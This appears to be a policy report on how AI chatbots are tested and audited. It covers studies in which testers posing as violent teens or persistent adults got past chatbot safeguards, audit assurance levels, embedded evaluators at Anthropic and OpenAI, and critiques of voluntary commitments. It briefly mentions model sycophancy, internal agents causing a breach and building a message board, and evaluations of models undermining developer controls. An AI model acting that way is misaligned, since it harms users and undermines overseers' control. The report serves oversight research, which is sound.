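The headline count of eight chatbots hides some of the differences between them. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* reports that the eight failed to stop the users *consistently*, which could describe a chatbot that helped half the time or one that helped every time. The percentages for each product are therefore more useful than the count.

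Those percentages are less precise than they look. AI CERTs puts the total at 720 responses, which would be 72 for each chatbot if the researchers divided them evenly. Claude's 68% would then be 49 refusals out of 72, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But several responses came from each scenario, and a chatbot that recognises the danger early in a scenario will probably keep refusing. If each chatbot either refused throughout a scenario or never refused in it, the study would in effect have 18 observations per chatbot, and the margin would double to about 22 points. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is still too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but a 10-point gap between two chatbots in the middle could be due to chance.

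OpenAI objected to how the researchers classified the responses. Some disagreement over classification is almost inevitable, because the same sentence can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asked for it. For example, a public building's address is easy to find, but providing it is worrying when the user has just talked about hurting the people inside.

OpenAI's rules seem to support counting such an answer as a failure, at least where the intent is clear. According to FedScoop, the company's Model Spec, its published guide to model behavior, tells models to refuse when context indicates illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context". Cases where the simulated boy sounded angry or unhappy but had not revealed a plan are harder to judge. The warning signs are more obvious to a grader who knows how the script ends than to a model that has received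 only the first few messages.

A count of useful information would also miss some failures. DeepSeek ended one conversation about rifles by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" This gives an attacker no useful information, but no sensible grader would call it a safe response.

### What each design can show

Claude resisted most of CCDH's requests but later complied with GAO's. These results don't really conflict, because the testers in the two studies posed as different people.

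| | GAO | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 4 | 10 |
| Scenarios | 2, with one per product | 18 |
| Simulated user | A persistent adult who works to get past refusals | A 13-year-old who signals an interest in violence |
| What the testers assessed | Whether the information, taken together, could support an attack | Whether each response helped or refused |
| Best use of the result | Finding out whether a determined person can succeed | Comparing how products treat a user who gives warning signs |
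| Main weakness | One attempt per product | Disputed grading of single responses |

We can learn little from GAO's design about ordinary teenagers, who rarely spend 12 hours defeating safeguards, or from CCDH's about a patient adversary. A product could therefore pass either test and fail the other. For example, an overcautious chatbot that ended the conversation at every mention of a weapon might do well with CCDH's users but still have a loophole that GAO's investigators would find within hours.

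Neither study would have detected the problem alleged in the Wan case. But someone outside OpenAI could use an ordinary account to simulate patients who want to stop taking a prescribed drug, and have doctors grade the replies. Such a test would be much safer to publish than one about attacks.

### How to build a stronger test

A better version of the GAO exercise would compare two groups of teams with similar skills. Both groups would get the same task, time limit and search engine, but only one would also get a chatbot. Experts would grade the results. If eight teams out of ten succeeded with the chatbot and seven without it, the chatbot would have made little visible difference. If only one succeeded without it, Anthropic's objection would be much weaker. The organisers would need to choose tasks that reveal planning skill without producing a working plan, which is difficult and would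 make the result less direct.

CCDH's design needs a different control, such as asking the same questions from an account whose user has shown no sign of violence. A chatbot that refuses only the worrying user is using the context, while one that refuses both may just be avoiding the topic, which would also leave hunters, novelists and students without answers.

Repetition would help both designs. By the formula above, ten successes in ten attempts on the same product would raise the lower bound on the success rate from 5% to about 74%. Different investigators should make the attempts, since otherwise all ten successes could come from one talented person's favourite trick. They should also use different types of account, for the reason SpaceXAI gave.

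The graders should not know which company's product wrote the answer or, in the search-engine comparison, whether an AI system was involved. This *blind grading* is especially valuable when the organiser has a known position, as CCDH does, or when a company grades its own product, as OpenAI did in its replay. Two people should grade each answer separately and publish how often they agreed, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

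The last addition is a retest after the company announces a fix. The testers should first repeat the old prompts to see whether they still work, then spend a fixed number of hours looking for a way around the fix. They should publish both results. Without that search, a developer could block one list of prompts and report complete success. Reuters did something similar when it checked xAI's restrictions on Grok.

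### Why testers risk their accounts

A doctoral student who wanted to repeat GAO's tests would be in a weaker position than GAO, which is a government agency with lawyers and a request from a senator. Companies' terms generally prohibit both harmful requests and attempts to get past safeguards, so the student would have to break those terms to find out whether a safeguard works.

The most likely consequence is a ban, which might interrupt the research halfway through and lock the student out of an account they use for other work. A legal threat is less likely but more frightening. In the United States, researchers worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and about a copyright law against circumventing technical protections. It is far from clear whether either law covers someone who only types clever prompts, and few students can afford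 the court case that would settle the question.

Companies have a decent reason for the bans. A researcher testing for bomb instructions and a criminal seeking them send the same messages, so criminals could evade the bans if companies exempted anyone who claimed to be testing. But a company can use the same rules to remove a critic, as Facebook did when it suspended the New York University researchers in 2021. Researchers who depend on continued access may also avoid the tests most likely to annoy the company.

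### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

A *safe harbour* is a promise of protection for people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal one and a technical one. Under the first, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under the second, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. An independent body such as a university could vet the researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal to anyone it had banned.

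Vetting researchers in advance keeps criminals out, but it can compromise covert testing. If the company learns which accounts belong to researchers, it can treat them differently, deliberately or not, and the test no longer reflects ordinary use. The independent body could keep the list of researchers private and identify one to the company only after their account is suspended. Letting researchers appeal suspensions requires no list, but they have to accept the interruption and trust the company to treat them fairly just after they have embarrassed it.

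A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor, and it doesn't help where the output itself is illegal, as sexual images of children are in many countries. Anyone testing Grok's protections against such images would need legal permission that the company could not give.

The other proposal concerns how flaws are handled after they are found. GAO sensibly withheld its prompts and methods from the public because they could help others repeat the exercise, but developers need enough detail to make repairs. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings and asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI, responding to the same investigation, had enough information to replay hundreds of requests and was the only one of the two companies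 to report a retest.

In a later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept a broad range of reports, and a shared channel for passing them to every affected developer. A useful report would include the product and version, the date, the type of account, the steps to reproduce the failure and how often it occurred. The tester would send it privately and agree a publication date, as security researchers commonly do with software makers.

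GAO's results are a good argument for the shared channel. Its investigators used common techniques to bypass the safeguards on all four platforms, so a weakness reported to one company may well exist at the other three. A private report to Google doesn't help a person harmed with the help of Grok. But sharing also tells more people about an unfixed flaw, including some at companies that are slow to repair their products, so whoever runs the channel would have to decide how much each developer needs to see.

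## Audits by evaluators with inside access

Tests from an ordinary account, like GAO's, can't show why a safeguard failed or whether anyone at the company already knew about the weakness. Finding that out requires reading internal records and talking to staff. In an *audit*, an outside party assesses, against stated criteria, whether a developer's claims are true and its controls work. How much the auditor can prove depends heavily on what the developer lets them see.

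### What an auditor can find inside a company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator and wants more access, so it has an interest in the argument. But the attack did happen during OpenAI's own testing, when no outside evaluator was watching.

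An auditor with access to unreleased versions of a model can trace when a bad behaviour first appeared in training. They can also check internal test logs to see whether a published failure rate includes every run or only the favourable ones. Incident records can be even more useful. Before the Hugging Face attack, different OpenAI teams each had a warning sign, and an auditor who saw all their records might have connected them.

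Interviews help because a company's written procedure may differ from what its staff do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Records of release decisions show who approved a model, what they had read and who objected. The public knows that testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

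An audit can also mislead even if it is right about what it examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. An auditor may approve a company's flagship product while a riskier internal model runs with broader permissions, as in the Medicare breach. The company may loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm once a developer connects it to software tools. The public product may be secure while thieves can steal the model's stored weights. The paper therefore recommends auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

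### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *assurance levels*, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Higher levels require more time, more access and greater independence from the developer. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
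| 2: moderate | Months at least | Also samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Carelessness, favourable results picked from a larger set, and gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Also the internals of all models, all relevant staff, and continuous access to internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
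| 4: very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and visits at short notice | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled resemble the rest. A clean result at either level should therefore not reassure a reader who distrusts the developer.

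In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Price is unlikely to stop a large developer from commissioning an audit. A $1 million audit would have cost Anthropic about 0.02% of its 2025 revenue. Companies worry more that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the Reuters report *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published by CNA. The paper suggests that auditors could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises, on monitored devices and under strict confidentiality agreements.

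The paper's nearly 50 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. All three stand to get work if companies adopt the paper's recommendations, which is a reason to treat the recommended minimum with some caution. The differences between the levels are still useful.

### One claim at each level

A developer might claim that, before release, it tested whether its model encourages patients to stop taking prescribed medicine. Such a test would be relevant to the Wan case.

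At level 1, an auditor could read the developer's report on the test and run new simulated patients through the model. After three weeks, the auditor might conclude, "We found no sign that the model regularly encourages patients to stop, and the company showed us a test report dated before the release." The auditor could not confirm that the developer ran the test as described.

At level 2, the auditor could check the report against a sample of the original logs, rerun some of the tests and ask the people who ran them what happened. The auditor could also check the release checklist to see whether anyone had considered the results, and confirm that the tested model was the one on sale. The auditor could then fairly conclude, "The developer ran this test before release, we reproduced a sample of its results, and the staff who approved the model had received them."

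Sampling has limits, though. Suppose the developer ran 200 tests and misreported 10 of them. The chance that a random sample misses all 10 is approximately:

(1 − share of logs sampled)¹⁰

If a developer misreports 10 of 200 tests, an auditor who checks 20 logs at random has about a 35% chance of missing all 10. Checking 50 logs reduces that chance to about 6%. These figures hold only if the 10 tests are on the list the developer provides. If the developer has left them off, the auditor could check every log on the list and find nothing wrong.

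At level 3, the auditor would have been present throughout, with continuous access to staff messages about safety. The auditor could conclude, "We followed the testing and the release decision as they happened, and found no other test with a worse result." The auditor would also have records of the company's computer use, which should reveal large undeclared training runs. A few hundred test conversations could still escape notice because they use so little computing power.

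Level 4 addresses the remaining possibility that someone deliberately altered the records. Tamper-evident logs would reveal changes, and several independently selected teams would check the evidence separately. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. For a claim about medical advice, level 2 would usually be enough to establish whether the test was run and whether its result affected the release.

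Even a level 4 audit could confirm the claim without showing that the model was safe, because the developer claimed only to have tested it. The test may have been poor, or the model may have failed. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but its required tests did not cover sycophancy. An auditor should therefore also judge whether the test was suitable and what result would have been good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the company's. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire once the system has changed enough to undermine them.

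### Who chooses, pays and publishes

An auditor with excellent access may still write a lenient report if the developer can replace them. The White House accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to carry out "independent assessments", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but it does not define "independent".

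The accord does not specify who chooses the auditor, so a company can approach several and hire the least demanding one. Brundage and colleagues would discourage this with standard terms of engagement. They would also require waiting periods before people move between a developer and its auditor, since someone auditing OpenAI who hopes to work there next year has a reason to be lenient now.

The accord also doesn't settle who pays. Under the paper's proposal, developers could pay at the lower levels, but from level 2 auditors should have other sources of income, and at level 3 the money must come from someone other than the audited company. This could be difficult to arrange for a voluntary audit, because someone else would have to decide it was worth several million dollars a year.

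Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. But the accord does not specify who chooses the models, teams and incidents to be examined. If a developer chose a well-protected product and excluded its internal agents, the audit could be accurate but irrelevant to the Hugging Face attack.

The accord also does not specify who may publish the findings, so the public may get only a press release. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version. At a minimum, the public version should state the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions.

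Disputes are probably the hardest problem under the accord. The board committee should ensure that "any issues identified are remediated", but the accord appoints no one to decide whether a disputed finding counts as an issue. If the auditor thinks a monitor misses too much and the company disagrees, the company's own board may make the final decision. Under the paper's proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Independent mediators would settle disputes over access, and if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

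Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, makes a similar criticism of the accord in *Schellman CEO* (2026). She objects that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm hired to review controls it helped design. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work.

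Her firm would benefit if more companies had to buy accredited audits, and strict accreditation might favour established firms over small research groups. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, which anyone can check by reading its single page. Her remedies need more evidence, and the best evidence comes from an industry outside AI.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluters

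In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested the effects of changing this arrangement.

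The system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than a proper audit usually cost. The researchers inferred that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

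The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
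- Independent technicians returned unannounced to a random 20% of the measurement sites to repeat the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The other factories still chose and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, technicians repeated some of those auditors' readings too, so the researchers could compare reported and real pollution in both groups.

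Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, which implies a rate of about 6%.

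The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not their client. This suggests that choosing evaluators with a good reputation may not be enough for AI developers. Qualifications and limits on repeat work, like those that Desai and the paper on AI auditing recommend, may also achieve little if the developer still controls the auditor's income.

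The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped independently, but it does not come from the random assignment. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

The Gujarat system is hard to copy for AI auditing. A second technician can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but a second AI auditor who reran a logged test might still disagree in good faith with the first about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many interchangeable audit firms, whereas few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they have different specialties. Assigning them at random could send a biosecurity group to investigate escaped agents.

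The biggest difference is that the factories had to accept whichever auditor they were assigned, because a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. An AI developer that disliked a randomly assigned auditor could leave a voluntary scheme. Developers could still copy parts of the system, for example by paying into a common fund and letting a second team recheck a random fifth of each auditor's tests.

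### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company for an extended period, with access to its systems and staff. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them, with what he called "employee-like access".

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent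 and rules out those who own shares in the company. Accenture may do excellent technical work, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable report than an evaluator with no other ties to Anthropic would.

The arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is much stronger. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information from its reports, but it can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question what Anthropic has removed.

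Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The final terms suggest that evaluators have some bargaining power, perhaps because there are few of them and both companies had made their promises in public.

Anthropic's other independent evaluators work under different terms from METR's. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which give evaluators different amounts of freedom. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

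UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Bank inspectors are more numerous, however, and work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continued permission. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. They can't review everything, but unlike outsiders, they can see what is there before choosing what to examine.

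### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers were accompanied on site and used computers that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report with detailed criticism it could act on. The public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, so outsiders had little basis for judging how serious the problems were.

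OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again.

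Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another organisation, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. That seems fair, although Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

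The published terms for Apollo are considerably tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors get, with some exclusions | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
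| Publication | METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports, with restrictions on what it learns from staff |
| Removed material | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including supporting evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

OpenAI has promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has used those grounds honestly. Apollo's right to explain its limits provides some protection, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

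The restrictions on staff are more troubling. If an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken. But if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who fears retaliation may say nothing. METR had proposed private staff interviews in October.

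Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, but the access it announced in November was not the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the programme and OpenAI's choice of evaluators. He thinks it plausible that the programme meets the White House accord, but that is mostly because the accord requires so little.

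METR's access at Anthropic is similar to level 2 of the four assurance levels and in some respects goes further, but it falls short of level 3 because Anthropic withholds the models' design. Apollo's four months and access to training records also resemble level 2, but only for the agreed claims about one kind of danger. Transluce's six weeks are closer to level 1 in length, although its staff will be on site.

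OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they are relevant to the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents but will reveal little about how ChatGPT advises patients or when OpenAI calls the police. Apollo did not announce a start date, but even if its team had begun on November 16, its four months would last until mid-March 2027.

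## Why critics hold that procedures are not enough

Some critics would object to relying on companies' procedures even if every evaluator now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI reported that the company had followed them. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made the general case in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, published in May 2024 just after the Seoul summit. It called safety frameworks useful as one layer of protection, but objected that companies can break them without serious repercussions and that the profit motive can erode safety even where intentions are good. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, who had concluded from their time there that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves.

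This complaint combines several arguments with different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others. Economists have tested some of these arguments in older industries, where voluntary schemes have run for decades.

### A completed process does not show that harm fell

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

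King and Lenox point out that the codes set standards for inputs but not for outputs. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. A firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. If a firm can do everything a code requires without reducing harm, its compliance is not evidence that harm fell.

Most promises AI developers make are to follow a procedure. A developer that promises to red-team its models keeps that promise whether it spends a week or a year red-teaming them. OpenAI ran its usual checks on an update to GPT-4o and still released a sycophantic model.

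A defender can fairly answer that results are sometimes impossible to count when harms are rare. King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their study because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. Nobody wants to judge safeguards against biological weapons by waiting for an attack, so inspecting the process is the best available option. But bad medical advice and sexualised images are common enough for a company to count before and after it changes something, so the defence is weak for those harms.

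The sociologist Lauren Edelman called the broader problem *symbolic compliance*. She studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but didn't make clear what employers had to do. Many created formal grievance procedures. Suppose an employee complains that she was passed over for promotion because of her race. The company hears the complaint on time, records it as a clash of personalities and promotes the same kind of people as before. The procedure works as written, and the company can point to it in court, but the employee's prospects haven't changed. King and Lenox cite Edelman's finding that the most visible organisations were the most likely to adopt such procedures.

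The managers in this example may sincerely believe that a fair procedure produces fair results. An AI company's staff could likewise believe that having a safety committee makes its releases safe, even if the committee has never stopped a launch. Outsiders would need to know what the committee had changed before giving the company credit for it.

### Companies write the standard they are judged by

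Luca Belli, a former Twitter researcher, objects that an AI company itself defines the harmful behaviour, picks the test and writes the framework. The company can therefore choose a standard it already meets and, if it later falls short, interpret that standard generously. Outsiders have no independent standard to judge it by.

The chemical firms had similar freedom. Each set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the trade association. Companies could "move at the pace that's right for them", according to an association publication that King and Lenox quote.

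The usual defence, that outsiders know too little to write a better standard, is partly true. But the nuclear industry found a way to use companies' knowledge without letting each company assess itself. American utilities founded its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the industry helps develop INPO's standards, but INPO makes the decision. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to establish standards. If they agreed on one definition of a serious incident, for example, no company could choose a definition to suit its own record.

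### Competition punishes the careful firm

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, AI policy writer Peter Wildeford describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. He wrote the piece, which covers the arguments on both sides, while at the Paris summit in February 2025.

Some invented numbers show how the dilemma works. Two rival companies each choose whether to spend three months on extra safety tests or skip them. The table gives one company's gain in each case, and its rival faces the same choice:

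| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 0 |
| Company skips | 4 | 1 |

The company gains more by skipping testing, whether its rival tests (4 rather than 3) or skips (1 rather than 0). Both companies therefore skip and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had tested.

A penalty for skipping changes the company's choice if it is greater than 1. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers, angry employees or a damaged reputation. A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter made a good case that such penalties are real. A company that drops a promise looks untrustworthy, may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders, and has to dismantle the teams and habits it built to keep the promise. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that thorough documentation can be a competitive advantage, because transparency reduces a responsible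 developer's exposure to lawsuits.

Critics and defenders disagree largely about whether a company gains more by cutting corners than it loses in reputation. Critics think it usually does, and defenders think it often doesn't. The loss also depends on whether anyone notices. If outsiders detect only one broken promise in five, the penalty has to be five times as large to deter as much as a certain one.

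Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that one firm's failure often harms the whole industry. The careless firm keeps its savings but shares the damage to its reputation with the other firms. Very large firms may act anyway. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it had reason to act even if smaller firms did nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic may be in a similar position. But a firm in that position can't make the others follow. According to a study of Responsible Care for the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, voluntary compliance by the majority may ultimately depend on coercing the minority who don't comply.

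The AI record so far supports the critics on the promises that require companies to give up the most. When Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in February 2026, it gave almost exactly the critics' reason, and its main competitors had also weakened their commitments.

### The people harmed have no say and no remedy

A village that limits its fishing protects fish that the villagers depend on. King and Lenox contrast this with Responsible Care, which the chemical firms created because their reputation was under threat. Pollution hurt the firms only by damaging that reputation, and the people who breathed the air were not members of the trade association. The association could therefore help its members by changing public perception without reducing pollution.

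Voluntary AI processes also tend to leave out the people they affect. The families in Tumbler Ridge had no say in when OpenAI should call the police, and the White House accord gives users and victims no role in any of its four layers of control. An injured person also can't base a claim on a promise made to the government or to nobody in particular.

Voluntary schemes can give outsiders a say. One of Responsible Care's six codes dealt with the surrounding community, and according to the Australian study, one of the programme's aims was to involve the community in decisions. An AI developer could ask patients and doctors to help set the pass mark for a test of medical advice, and no law prevents it from publishing their recommendations.

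The lack of a remedy is harder for a company to fix by itself. Wildeford replies that existing law already addresses much of the problem. After a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 law, though the fine did not compensate the voters.

His better point is that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company's precautions with those of similar companies. When most developers adopt a precaution voluntarily, a victim can use that against a developer that did not. But King and Lenox describe how this can also help a defendant. A chemical firm accused of causing damage could cite its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A common standard that is too low may therefore hurt the victims of companies that meet it.

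### Visible procedure can delay stronger rules

A programme that does little about harm could still persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. The researcher Michael Givel concluded from the trade association's previously confidential documents that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in an early version of their own study of the programme's effects. The association was founded in the nineteenth century, and its original purpose, according to King and Lenox, was to protect its members from harmful government regulation.

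The argument assumes that the programme relieves political pressure and that the law that would otherwise have passed is better than the programme. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* provides some support for the first assumption. They found that after the crisis of the Bhopal era, an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more than it would have before, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had its new self-regulatory institution. Part of this protection may have been deserved, if membership made firms safer.

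The second premise is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe a law that was never passed. Fear of regulation can also produce real improvements. In a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise, the firms that would lose most if the programme collapsed and stricter rules followed cut pollution even while others do nothing.

A practical test of an AI developer is whether it supports binding rules that require what it already claims to do. A company that promises to disclose incidents and then lobbies against a rule requiring it is using the promise as a substitute for the rule. OpenAI passed this test on one point in Sydney, where Jason Kwon backed mandatory disclosure of incidents like the Medicare breach.

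### The case for starting with voluntary measures

In defense of voluntary processes, Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write in advance, especially when researchers poorly understand both the dangers and the protections. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. Full environmental reviews under the act sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

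If Congress had copied the 2023 White House commitments into law that summer, companies' lawyers and safety staff would have concentrated on red-teaming major public releases, which was the wrong stage of development for preventing the Medicare breach. Anthropic makes a similar point about uncertainty in its own evaluations, as does OpenAI about the lack of standards for embedded evaluators.

This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law too early, but a much weaker one against general duties. A requirement to tell victims promptly about a breach would have been as useful in 2026 as in 2023, however much the models had changed.

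Companies also know things that regulators don't. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper on lessons from aviation and nuclear power, recommends that industry groups use frontier developers' expertise and resources to address emerging risks without overburdening those developers. Only OpenAI's staff could see the message board its agents had built or could have closed it in June. But outsiders can learn such things if a company gives them access, as OpenAI gave UK AISI, METR and Redwood.

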